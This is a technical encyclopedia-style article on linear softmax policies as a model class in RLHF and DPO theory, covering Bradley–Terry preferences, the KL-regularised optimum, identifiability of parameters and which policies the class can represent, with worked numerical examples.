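# Linear softmax policies in the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback

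## Preference training and the policy classes used to study it

A linear softmax policy is a simplified mathematical stand-in for a language model. It scores each possible response to a prompt with a weighted sum of fixed numerical features, and the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of its score. Theorists use it to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that train a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. They can prove few exact results about the training of a modern language model, because its billions of adjustable weights interact in complicated ways. A linear softmax policy has a single list of weights, which makes it possible to prove, for example, how many comparisons the training needs or what happens when no setting of the weights gives the right behaviour.

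### Prompts, responses and preferences

A prompt x is the text that a user supplies, and a response y is the whole text returned. A policy π assigns to every prompt a probability distribution over responses, and π(y|x) is the probability of response y given prompt x. A language model is a policy that produces its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but most of the theory treats the response as a single choice. Reinforcement learning researchers call this setup a contextual bandit. The policy receives a prompt and returns one response, which does not affect the next prompt.

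A reward function r(x,y) attaches a number to each response, higher for better ones. Nobody observes the true reward r*. Labellers see two responses to the same prompt and pick one, and the standard link between their picks and r* is the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x,y₁) − r*(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

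The function σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-reward response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1, and 88% if the gap is 2. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all preferences unchanged. The model also restricts how people can choose. If labellers pick A over B and B over C more often than not, they must pick A over C more often than either, so the model does not fit a population in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

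### The objective and its optimum

Preference training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a pretrained model that its developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The aim is a policy with high reward that stays near this starting point. With ρ for the distribution of prompts, the usual objective is

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))],

with x drawn from ρ and y from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate, and β > 0 sets how much that separation costs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for the penalty: a learned reward is accurate only near the text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

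If π may be any policy at all, the best one has a formula. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

The normaliser Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Now put this expression for r into the objective for a single prompt. The π_ref terms cancel, and what remains is

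β log Z(x) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x)).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique maximiser.

For example, a prompt might have three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference policy and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the optimal probabilities are about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With β = 0.5, they are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. With β = 5, the penalty keeps them close to the reference policy, at 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, so the worst response is still the most likely. In every case, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with reward, so a response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward.

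### Two routes from comparisons to a policy

Two-stage RLHF begins by fitting a reward model r_ω, with adjustable parameters ω, to a set of comparisons. Write y_w for the response that the labeller chose and y_l for the one rejected. Under the Bradley–Terry model, maximum likelihood means minimising

L_R(ω) = −E[log σ(r_ω(x,y_w) − r_ω(x,y_l))].

The second stage puts r_ω into the objective J and searches for a policy that maximises J, typically with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and shifts probability towards those that score higher. This takes a lot of compute because the model has to keep generating text while it trains.

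Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the reward model. The rearranged formula above expresses a reward through its own optimal policy. In the difference between two responses to one prompt, the awkward term β log Z(x) cancels. Putting the trainable policy π_θ in place of π* gives a loss that involves only policies:

L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β log [π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])].

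The log-ratio, log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), is the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference policy. Multiplied by β, it is the implicit reward. DPO thus fits a reward model with the implicit reward in place of r_ω. Its gradient pushes the log-probability of y_w up and that of y_l down, with most weight on the pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. In a summarisation test by Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 as judge preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for a PPO-trained model.

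*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats DPO as binary logistic prediction, in which the input is a prompt with two responses and the label records which response was preferred. The prediction compares the ratios of the responses' probabilities under the policy to those under the reference policy, and ranking the responses by probability alone can give the opposite order. In the example with β = 5, the optimal policy is more likely to give the worst response than the best, yet its implicit reward ranks all three responses correctly because the best response's probability increased by the largest factor relative to the reference policy.

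### Tabular, linear and neural policies

Both routes need a policy class, the set of policies that training can reach. The closed-form optimum came from a search over every possible policy, but no language model can represent them all. Theorists call a problem realisable when the true reward or the optimal policy lies inside the class being fitted, and misspecified when it lies outside. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, point out that most theory assumes realisability, which often fails in practice. Their example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, a policy of 175 billion parameters trained with a reward model of 6 billion.

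Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, write the common classes with a single template,

π_θ(y|x) = exp(f_θ(x,y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f_θ(x,y′)),

and the classes differ in the score f_θ.

In the tabular class, every prompt–response pair has its own free parameter, f_θ(x,y) = θ_{x,y}. The class can represent any policy with positive probabilities, and the DPO loss is easy to analyse. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) still uses this setting, with K responses and arbitrary preference probabilities between them. The loss there is convex in the implicit rewards because each term is a convex function of the difference between two of them, but the minimiser generally has no closed form. DPO itself was derived in the tabular setting. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) observe in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that the derivation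 assumes a policy class containing every conditional distribution, while a real model has far fewer parameters than there are prompt–response pairs.

In the tabular class, nothing learned on one prompt carries over to another. A comparison on prompt x affects the loss only through θ_{x,y_w} and θ_{x,y_l}. The loss doesn't depend on the parameters of a prompt without comparisons, so training that starts at the reference policy leaves the policy on that prompt unchanged, even if the prompt differs from one in the data only by a comma. A theory limited to this class therefore can't explain generalization to new prompts, which is most of what makes preference training useful. The table is also too large to store. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each prompt has about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens.

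In the neural class, f_θ is a neural network and θ its weights. Networks do generalise between prompts, and they resist proof for a reason visible in the gradient. For any score function,

∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) = ∇_θ f_θ(x,y) − E[∇_θ f_θ(x,y′)], with y′ drawn from π_θ(·|x).

In a network, the vector ∇_θ f_θ(x,y) depends on θ, so each update changes how the next update on one response will affect all the others. The difference in score between two responses is no longer linear in θ, so the convexity argument fails, and a proof has to follow the whole course of training instead of describing one minimum. The network may also be unable to represent the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues describe the implicit rewards that a network can express as a low-dimensional curved surface in the much larger space of all reward functions, and the true reward will usually lie off that surface.

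The linear softmax class is between the two. It uses a fixed feature map φ, which turns a prompt x and a response y into a vector of d numbers, and a parameter vector θ of the same length. The score is the inner product θ·φ(x,y), so its gradient with respect to θ is φ(x,y) for every θ. Prompts share parameters, so comparisons on one prompt can change the policy on others. For example, if one feature is 1 when a response contains a citation and 0 otherwise, comparisons on history questions that favour cited answers raise the weight on that feature, and the policy then cites more on chemistry questions as well. If people want citations in history but not in chemistry, the features have to distinguish the two subjects. The tabular class is the special case with one indicator feature for each prompt-response pair, in which prompts share no parameters.

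### The two forms of the linear class

Papers define the class in two ways. The plain form is

π_θ(y|x) ∝ exp(θ·φ(x,y)),

where ∝ means "proportional to", with the normaliser left out. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, use this form under the name "loglinear", with bounds on the length of θ and of the feature vectors. The reference policy may or may not be a member, depending on whether the features can reproduce it. The reference-weighted form is

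π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(θ·φ(x,y)/β).

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define the class this way. Setting θ = 0 always gives the reference policy, and θ describes only the change from it. The form also matches the closed-form optimum term by term, so if the true reward is linear, r*(x,y) = θ*·φ(x,y), then the optimal policy is π_θ* and the problem is realisable.

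The choice shows up in the DPO loss. Write Δφ = φ(x,y_w) − φ(x,y_l) for the difference in features between the chosen and the rejected response. The normalisers cancel in both forms, which leaves

- plain form: −E[log σ(β θ·Δφ − β log [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])],
- reference-weighted form: −E[log σ(θ·Δφ)].

The second expression is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. It is also the reward-model loss L_R for a linear reward with the same features. β drops out of this loss and is needed only to convert θ back into probabilities. The first expression is logistic regression with a known offset for each pair. (Nika and colleagues print the offset without its factor β; the factor follows from the general DPO loss.) Both losses are convex in θ, so existing statistical methods for logistic regression apply directly.

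### Where the class came from

The linear softmax policy is much older than RLHF. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 2000) used it as the worked example of a policy trained by following the gradient of expected reward. The paper described it as a Gibbs distribution in a linear combination of features and named multi-layer networks as the non-linear alternative. By the time of Agarwal and colleagues' paper, the linear softmax policy was a standard case in the theory of policy gradients, between tabular policies and neural networks in complexity.

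Linear softmax policies entered the theory of RLHF through linear reward models. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assumed a true reward of the form θ·φ(x,y) and proved how fast maximum likelihood recovers θ from comparisons. They motivate φ as a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, and acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT could keep training those features during reward learning, while their analysis holds them fixed. The policies in that paper pick the response with the highest learned reward. When the objective includes a KL penalty, a linear reward leads directly to a linear softmax policy, and Foster and colleagues credit Xiong and colleagues and Cen and colleagues with earlier use of that class for language model alignment. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) still use it in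 *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* to compare DPO on a fixed dataset with DPO on freshly sampled responses.

### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, y | prompt and response |
| y_w, y_l | chosen and rejected response in a comparison |
| r*, r_ω | true reward and fitted reward model |
| π_ref, π_θ | reference policy and trained policy |
| π* | policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective under r* |
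| β | weight on the KL penalty |
| Z(x) | normaliser for prompt x |
| φ, d | feature map and its number of features |
| θ | parameter vector of the policy |
| Δφ | φ(x,y_w) − φ(x,y_l) |
| log-ratio | log π_θ − log π_ref for a given prompt and response |
| implicit reward | β times the log-ratio |

The papers use different notation. Kim and colleagues write γ for the KL weight and do not divide by β in the exponent, so their parameter vector equals θ/β in the symbols above. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* uses β for what is 1/β here. Nika and colleagues call the reference policy μ and give the policy its own feature map ψ, which need not match the reward's features.

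## How the log-ratio determines the parameters

In a linear softmax policy, the log-ratio of a response equals a linear function of its features minus a term shared by every response to the same prompt. Subtracting the log-ratios of two responses to the same prompt removes the shared term and leaves a linear equation in θ. With enough of these equations, anyone who can compute probabilities under both the trained and reference policies can solve for θ and recover the reward implied by the trained policy.

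### The log-ratio in the two forms

With its normaliser written out, the reference-weighted form is

π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(θ·φ(x,y)/β) / Z_θ(x), where Z_θ(x) = Σ_y′ π_ref(y′|x) exp(θ·φ(x,y′)/β).

Dividing by π_ref(y|x) and taking logarithms gives

log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = θ·φ(x,y)/β − log Z_θ(x).

Z_θ(x) sums over all responses, so it has the same value for y and for any other response y′ to that prompt. Subtract the two log-ratios and multiply by β:

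β × (log-ratio of y − log-ratio of y′) = θ·(φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′)).

The right-hand side is the difference in reward between y and y′ when the reward is θ·φ. In the reference-weighted form, θ is therefore the reward parameter, and β converts log-ratios into units of reward. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines the implicit reward as β times the log-ratio plus an arbitrary function of the prompt. Like the normaliser, this function cancels in every comparison between responses to the same prompt. The normaliser cancels only if both responses share it, which they do not when the policy is linear token by token.

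For the plain form, suppose first that the reference policy belongs to the class, with parameter θ_ref. Write N_θ(x) = Σ_y′ exp(θ·φ(x,y′)) for the normaliser. The log-ratio is then

(θ − θ_ref)·φ(x,y) − [log N_θ(x) − log N_θref(x)].

The bracket depends only on the prompt, so β times the difference between two log-ratios is β(θ − θ_ref)·(φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′)). If the true reward is θ*·φ, the optimal policy has to make this equal to θ*·(φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′)) for every pair, and the choice

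θ = θ_ref + θ*/β

does so. A plain-form parameter therefore mixes the habits of the reference policy with the reward, and β sets the proportions. Two models trained on the same preferences from different starting points end with different values of θ. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, use the relation in the other direction. They first estimate β(θ − θ_ref) from preference labels, then divide by β and add θ_ref to get the policy.

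The reward and the policy may also use different features. Nika and colleagues show that the optimum still lies in the plain class if the reference policy does and if every reward feature is a linear combination of policy features. Their proof leaves out the factor 1/β. A solution exists either way, but without the factor the proof doesn't show how the solution grows as β shrinks. Their class also limits the length of θ, and the optimal θ exceeds any fixed limit when β is small enough.

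### A prompt with three responses

Take one prompt with responses A, B and C, two features, θ = (0.5, −0.25) and β = 0.5, in the reference-weighted form.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| features | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| reward θ·φ | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| π_ref × exp(reward/β) | 1.359 | 0.182 | 0.2 |
| trained probability | 0.781 | 0.105 | 0.115 |
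| log-ratio | 0.445 | −1.055 | −0.555 |
| implicit reward | 0.223 | −0.527 | −0.277 |

The fourth row sums to the normaliser, 1.741, and dividing each entry by it gives the trained probabilities. We can recover θ from the log-ratios by comparing A and B with C, whose features are both zero. The features of A minus those of C are (1, 0), so the first weight is 0.5 × (0.445 + 0.555) = 0.5. The features of B minus those of C are (0, 1), so the second weight is 0.5 × (−1.055 + 0.555) = −0.25.

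C has a reward of 0 and an implicit reward of −0.277. The difference is β log Z = 0.5 × log 1.741 = 0.277, and the implicit rewards of A and B are also 0.277 below their rewards. C's probability drops from 0.2 to 0.115 because A has a higher reward and the probabilities must add to one. A negative implicit reward therefore shows only that a response lost probability to other responses.

The gap depends on the prompt and on β. It always lies between the average reward under the reference policy, which is 0.175 here, and the highest reward, 0.5. With a large β it approaches the average, and with a small β it approaches the maximum. Implicit rewards for different prompts therefore have different zero points. If the reference policy already answers one prompt well, a response to that prompt with a negative implicit reward can have a higher true reward than a response to another prompt with a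 positive implicit reward.

Rafailov and colleagues describe the same subtraction as a projection. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Subtracting β log Z from any reward function gives the member of its equivalence class for which the average of exp(reward/β) under the reference policy equals one on every prompt. In the table, A, B and C satisfy this condition because π_ref times the exponential of the log-ratio is the trained probability, and the trained probabilities sum to one.

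The plain form can represent the same policy. Here θ_ref = (log 2.5, log 1.5) = (0.916, 0.405), since C has zero features and A and B are 2.5 and 1.5 times as likely as C under the reference policy. Adding θ*/β = (1, −0.5) gives the plain-form weights (1.916, −0.095). The weight on the second feature is close to zero even though its reward weight is negative, because the reference policy already favoured B over C, so plain-form weights should not be read as rewards.

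### DPO as logistic regression

In preference training, the learner has only labelled comparisons, not the optimal policy's probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, labellers prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(θ*·(φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₂))). The labels therefore follow a logistic regression on feature differences with no intercept. In the example, labellers choose A over C 62% of the time, B over C 44% and A over B 68%. The log-odds of these frequencies are 0.5, −0.25 and 0.75. The comparisons with C give the two weights directly, and the comparison of A with B is a check, since its log-odds must equal 0.5 − (−0.25). With finitely many labels, the frequencies are noisy, so the estimate has sampling error.

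DPO with the reference-weighted form fits exactly this regression. The plain form's offset comes from grouping the trained and reference probabilities separately inside the logistic function:

β log [π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]
= β log [π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_l|x)] − β log [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]
= β θ·Δφ − β log [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

The last term, the offset, doesn't involve θ, so the learner can compute it for each pair before training begins. Nika and colleagues call the result a logistic regression in d + 1 dimensions, with a dummy variable for the offset. The coefficient of that variable is fixed, so the learner estimates only d parameters.

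The paper's main text omits a β from the offset, which the appendix restores, and the omission matters for anyone who implements the printed loss. With the correct offset and a reference policy inside the class, the minimiser on unlimited data is θ_ref + θ*/β. Without the β it is (θ_ref + θ*)/β, which also divides the reference policy's weights by β. The two versions agree only at β = 1. In the example, the misprinted loss would give probabilities of 0.878, 0.071 and 0.052, making B more likely than C, although C has the higher reward and the correct optimum ranks C above B. If labellers had no preferences (θ* = 0), training with the misprinted loss at β = 0.1 would multiply θ_ref by ten instead of leaving the policy unchanged.

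The regression view also explains why the linear class is so much easier to analyse than a network. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) writes the Hessian of the DPO loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes its curvature, as a sum of two parts. One part adds up the outer products of the gradients of the predicted log-odds, with positive weights, and can never curve downwards. The other multiplies the prediction error on each pair by the second derivative of the predicted log-odds, and can have either sign. For a linear softmax policy, the predicted log-odds are a linear function of θ plus a constant, so their gradient is the same at every θ and their second derivative is zero. In the plain form what remains is

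(β²/n) Σ_i σ′(u_i) Δφ_i Δφ_iᵀ,

where u_i is the predicted log-odds for pair i and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. In the reference-weighted form the factor β² disappears.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* lists strong convexity as a further advantage. A strongly convex loss curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. The loss has this property on a bounded parameter set if the feature differences in the data span all d dimensions. If they don't, the loss is flat in any direction orthogonal to all of them.

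### A reference policy outside the plain class

The relation θ = θ_ref + θ*/β assumes that some parameter vector θ_ref reproduces the reference policy. If none does, the learner can still compute the offset and minimise the loss, because both need only the reference probabilities. But the implicit reward is then β θ·φ(x,y) − β log π_ref(y|x), up to a term that depends only on the prompt, and log π_ref contains a component that no choice of θ can cancel.

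Dropping the second feature from the example with three responses leaves A with feature value 1 and B and C with 0. Every plain-form policy then gives B and C equal probability, while the reference policy gives them 0.3 and 0.2. Every plain-form policy therefore lowers B relative to C, which implies a preference for C under the DPO loss. At β = 0.5, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers B to C is σ(−0.5 log 1.5), or 45%, for every θ. If labellers are in fact indifferent between B and C, no amount of data can correct this prediction. The reference-weighted form with the same feature predicts 50%, which is correct in this case.

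A linear reward therefore does not guarantee that the plain form is realisable. In this example, if the reward depends only on the remaining feature, the ratio of B to C in the optimal policy is still 3 to 2, and no policy in the plain class has that ratio. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the class contains both the reference policy and the optimal policy. The log-ratio of two policies in the class is linear in the features, up to a function of the prompt, so their assumption implies that the reward is too.

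The reference-weighted form is the plain form with one more feature, log π_ref(y|x), whose weight is fixed at 1. This feature guarantees that the class contains the reference policy. Gopalan and colleagues guarantee this for general policy classes by taking the reference policy to be the member at the starting parameter θ₀, where the implicit reward is zero for every response. This matches the usual practice of starting preference training with a neural network that is a copy of the reference policy.

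### What comparisons leave undetermined

Because preferences depend only on reward gaps, even unlimited comparisons cannot reveal a shift in reward that applies equally to all responses to a prompt. The realisability condition is also weaker than it looks, because it does not restrict this shift. Kim and colleagues point out that if the optimal policy lies in the reference-weighted class, the true reward has the form θ*·φ(x,y) + c(x), where c can be any function of the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards differing only by such a function lead to the same optimal policy, so a learner who only wants the policy does not need to know c.

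The data can also leave the parameters undetermined in a more damaging way. If a direction v in parameter space satisfies v·Δφ = 0 for every pair that labellers compared, then θ and θ + v give the same predictions about the data and the same DPO loss. They still define different policies if v·Δφ ≠ 0 for some uncompared pair of responses to the same prompt.

If, for each prompt x, v·φ(x,y) is the same for every response y, then θ and θ + v define the same policy. For example, a feature that counts the words in the prompt adds the same amount to every response's score. The normaliser cancels this amount, so the learner can give the feature any weight without changing the policy.

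If v·φ(x,y) varies among possible responses, the two parameters define different policies that fit the data equally well. Suppose one feature records whether a response contains a citation, and labellers saw only pairs in which both responses had citations or neither did. A weight of 0 on that feature fits the labels as well as a weight of 5, but with β = 1 the larger weight multiplies the odds of a response with a citation by about 148. Gradient descent leaves the weight at its initial value, because every gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the feature differences in the data, and for this feature those differences are all 0. The initial weight, rather than anyone's preferences, therefore determines how the policy treats citations.

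Theorists rule out these cases by assumption. Kim and colleagues assume that all eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the features among responses to the same prompt, under the optimal policy, are at least some λ > 0. For every unit vector v, the variance of v·φ within a prompt is then at least λ on average, so responses differ to some extent in every direction. They also allow a weaker version in which the weights must sum to zero. Zhou and colleagues impose the same constraint to make θ unique.

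Requiring the weights to sum to zero works for some feature maps and not others. With a single prompt and one indicator feature per response, adding the same number to every weight leaves the policy unchanged, and the constraint removes exactly that freedom. With indicator features for several prompts, each prompt's weights can be shifted separately without changing the policy, and one equation can't rule out all of these shifts. In the three-response example, any change to the weights changes the policy, and the true weights sum to 0.25, so the constraint would exclude them.

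### When the logistic link is wrong or unknown

All of this assumes the Bradley–Terry model's logistic link, the curve that converts reward differences into choice probabilities. This link fixes the scale of θ. For example, a 62% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5 only because the model assumes this curve.

A departure from the preference model does little harm if its form is known. Zhou and colleagues consider labels that a privacy mechanism flips at random with a known probability q < 1/2. At q = 0.1, labellers' 62% preference for A over C appears in the data as 60%, and their 44% preference for B over C as 45%. A learner who ignored the flips and used only the comparisons with C would estimate θ as (0.397, −0.200), about a fifth too small in magnitude. The flips are easy to correct for because the logistic log-likelihood is linear in the label z, which is 1 or 0. Replacing z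 by (z − q)/(1 − 2q) makes the expected loss equal to that on clean labels, so θ remains identified.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) does not assume a known link. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response is an unknown non-decreasing function of the reward difference, and that the optimal policy lies in the policy class. The preferences then follow what econometrics calls a single-index model, in which the prompt and responses affect the choice only through one number. Under a KL constraint, that number is the difference between two log-ratios. β cannot be separated from the link, because multiplying the log-ratio difference by β and then applying an unknown function is the same as applying another unknown function directly.

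If the scale of the link is unknown, preferences cannot identify the scale of θ in a linear softmax policy, just as they cannot identify β. Doubling θ and stretching the link to twice its width leaves every predicted preference unchanged, but it changes the policy. An error in the link's scale therefore has the same effect as an error in β. If labellers in the example chose more consistently, with link σ(2z) instead of σ(z), ordinary DPO would return 2θ. At β = 0.5, the trained probabilities would be about 0.92, 0.03 and 0.05, which is the optimal policy for β = 0.25.

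Kallus avoids this problem by maximising reward under a fixed limit κ on the KL divergence, instead of applying a penalty β per unit of divergence. Anyone who knows θ up to a positive factor can then adjust β until the divergence equals κ, and will get the same policy whatever the factor is. In the example, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 0.174 from the reference policy. With κ = 0.174, a learner whose θ is twice the true value gets the same probabilities by using β = 1 instead of 0.5. This works only if the limit binds, meaning that a policy that always gives the best response would exceed it. The limit binds in the example because always answering A gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.693.

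When the link is unknown except that it is increasing, the data determine the order of the reward gaps but not necessarily their proportions, so more than the scale can be lost. Kallus proves that the proportions can be recovered when prompts have at least three responses and the gaps in the data vary finely enough. The argument uses the fact that the gap from response A to response B equals the gap from A to C plus the gap from C to B. Any transformation of the gaps that preserves all such sums over a continuous range must be a rescaling.

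A single prompt with three responses falls well short of this. The true gaps in the example are 0.75 between A and B, 0.5 between A and C, and 0.25 between C and B. The parameter (0.9, −0.1) gives gaps of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, in the same order, so some increasing link reproduces the observed preferences exactly. Under the same divergence budget, this parameter leads to a policy that gives B more probability than C (0.122 against 0.093), whereas the true optimum gives B less (0.105 against 0.115).

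## Which policies the class contains and which it excludes

A linear softmax policy has d weights, and the set of all policies usually has far more than d dimensions, so the choice of features rules out most policies before training begins. The excluded policies include some that people might well want, such as one that gives medium-length answers higher probability than both short and long ones.

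### Counting dimensions

For one prompt with K possible responses, all with positive probability under the reference policy, the log-ratios form a vector with K entries. In the reference-weighted form, this vector is Φθ/β with the constant log Z_θ subtracted from every entry, where the rows of the K × d matrix Φ are the feature vectors. As θ varies, Φθ/β covers a linear subspace of dimension at most d. Only the differences between entries affect the policy, and K entries have K − 1 independent differences. Up to an additive constant, the reachable log-ratios therefore fill a subspace of dimension at most min(d, K − 1).

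With N prompts, a policy has N(K − 1) degrees of freedom, but the linear class still has d parameters. Let y₀ be a baseline response for each prompt x. The class contains every policy with positive probabilities, and so equals the tabular class, exactly when the N(K − 1) vectors φ(x,y) − φ(x,y₀) with y ≠ y₀ are linearly independent, which requires d ≥ N(K − 1). In that case, some θ produces any desired set of log-ratio differences. If the vectors are dependent, these differences obey the same dependence for every θ, and the class excludes any policy that violates it.

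In the example with responses A, B and C, the features were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The feature differences between A and C and between B and C are linearly independent, so the class contains every positive policy on that prompt. If a second prompt has the same features, a policy over both prompts has four degrees of freedom, but the class still has only two parameters. Every policy in the class must then shift the log-odds of A against C by the same amount on both prompts.

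A class can rank responses correctly on many more prompts than it can fit exactly. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, analyse a linear output layer that turns a context vector of length h into scores for V tokens. With the context vectors held fixed, this is a linear softmax policy with Vh parameters, and it can match arbitrary positive distributions on at most h contexts. They prove that if the context vectors are random and the policy only has to rank k randomly chosen tokens above all the others in each context, the number of contexts it can handle grows like Vh/k, up to logarithmic factors. With V = 50,000, h = 1,000 and k = 1, the policy can match arbitrary positive distributions on at most 1,000 contexts, but it can rank the chosen token first on something like 50 million, ignoring the logarithmic factors.

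### Zero probabilities and the size of θ

In the plain form, every response has a positive probability. The same is true in the reference-weighted form, except for responses that the reference policy already excludes. Training can therefore make a forbidden response rare but cannot rule it out. For the same reason, the class excludes a policy that always gives the same answer when the reference policy allows others. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, note that the KL-regularised optimum converges to the highest-reward response as β approaches zero. No positive β reaches that limit. In the example with A, B and C, lowering β to 0.05 still leaves C with a probability of about 0.00002.

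Theorists usually limit the length of θ as well, which excludes more. Suppose every feature vector has length at most 1, and compare two parameters at distance δ = ‖θ − θ′‖. No score θ·φ differs by more than δ between them. The log of the normaliser differs by at most δ too, because each term in the sum changes by a factor between e^(−δ) and e^δ. A log-probability is a score minus a log-normaliser, so

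π_θ(y|x) / π_θ′(y|x) ≤ exp(2‖θ − θ′‖).

If the exponent is θ·φ/β, the bound becomes exp(2‖θ − θ′‖/β). Kim and colleagues leave β out of the exponent and restrict θ to length at most R, so every policy in their class stays within a factor of exp(2R) of the reference policy. With R = 3, this factor is about 403, so a response with a reference probability of one in a million can't rise above about 0.0004, however good it is.

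In the plain form, θ = 0 is the uniform policy, so a limit B on the length of θ caps every probability at exp(2B)/K. This matters little when K is small, but with 10^470 possible responses, B would have to be about 541 for any one of them to have a probability of one half. A plain-form policy over whole responses with a moderate B is therefore close to uniform, and almost all the responses it covers are gibberish. The reference-weighted form avoids this problem because the reference policy already concentrates on sensible text.

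### Preferences that change with the prompt

The normaliser cancels any feature that depends only on the prompt, so such a feature cannot by itself make a preference between responses vary with the prompt. Let h be 1 for history prompts and 0 for chemistry prompts, and let c be 1 for responses with a citation and 0 for those without. With only these two features, training shifts the log-odds of a cited response against an uncited one by θ_c/β on every prompt, so no choice of weights makes the policy cite more than the reference policy in history and less in chemistry.

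Adding the product hc, which statisticians call an interaction, as a third feature changes the shift to (θ_c + θ_hc h)/β. The weights θ_c = −1 and θ_hc = 2 then give a shift of −1/β in chemistry (h = 0) and +1/β in history (h = 1). Listing such products by hand becomes unmanageable, since 100 properties of prompts and 100 properties of responses have 10,000 products. A pretrained network can supply features that combine the two, because it takes the prompt and the response together as input.

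### Responses inside the convex hull

Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, the reference policy is uniform, and the only feature is length, coded −1, 0 and 1. Writing t for θ/β, the medium answer has probability

1 / (e^(−t) + 1 + e^t).

Since e^t + e^(−t) is at least 2, the probability of a medium answer is at most 1/3, with equality only at t = 0. Training can favour short answers or long ones, but any nonzero weight makes medium answers less likely.

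The same limit applies whenever a response's feature vector lies in the convex hull of the others' feature vectors, meaning that it is a weighted average of them. Let φ(x,y₀) = Σ w_i φ(x,y_i), with non-negative weights that sum to one. The normaliser is the same for all responses, so the log-ratios satisfy the same equation:

log-ratio of y₀ = Σ w_i × (log-ratio of y_i).

An average cannot exceed its largest term, so at least one other response always gains as much as y₀ in relative terms. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means also gives a ceiling on the probability itself:

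π_θ(y₀|x) / (1 − π_θ(y₀|x)) ≤ π_ref(y₀|x) × Π (w_i / π_ref(y_i|x))^(w_i),

where the product runs over responses with positive weight. For the uniform reference policy the right-hand side is 1/2, which gives the limit of 1/3 again. If the reference probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for short, medium and long, the medium answer can rise slightly, to 0.224, but the short one then rises to 0.39. A reference policy that gives the medium answer 0.8 and the others 0.1 each keeps it in first place, although training can't raise it any further.

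If a response's features lie outside the convex hull of the others', some direction v gives it a strictly higher score than every other response. Moving θ far enough along v brings that response's probability as close to 1 as desired. In the length example, adding squared length as a second feature moves the three answers to (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The medium answer is now a corner of the triangle they form, and a negative weight on squared length raises its probability.

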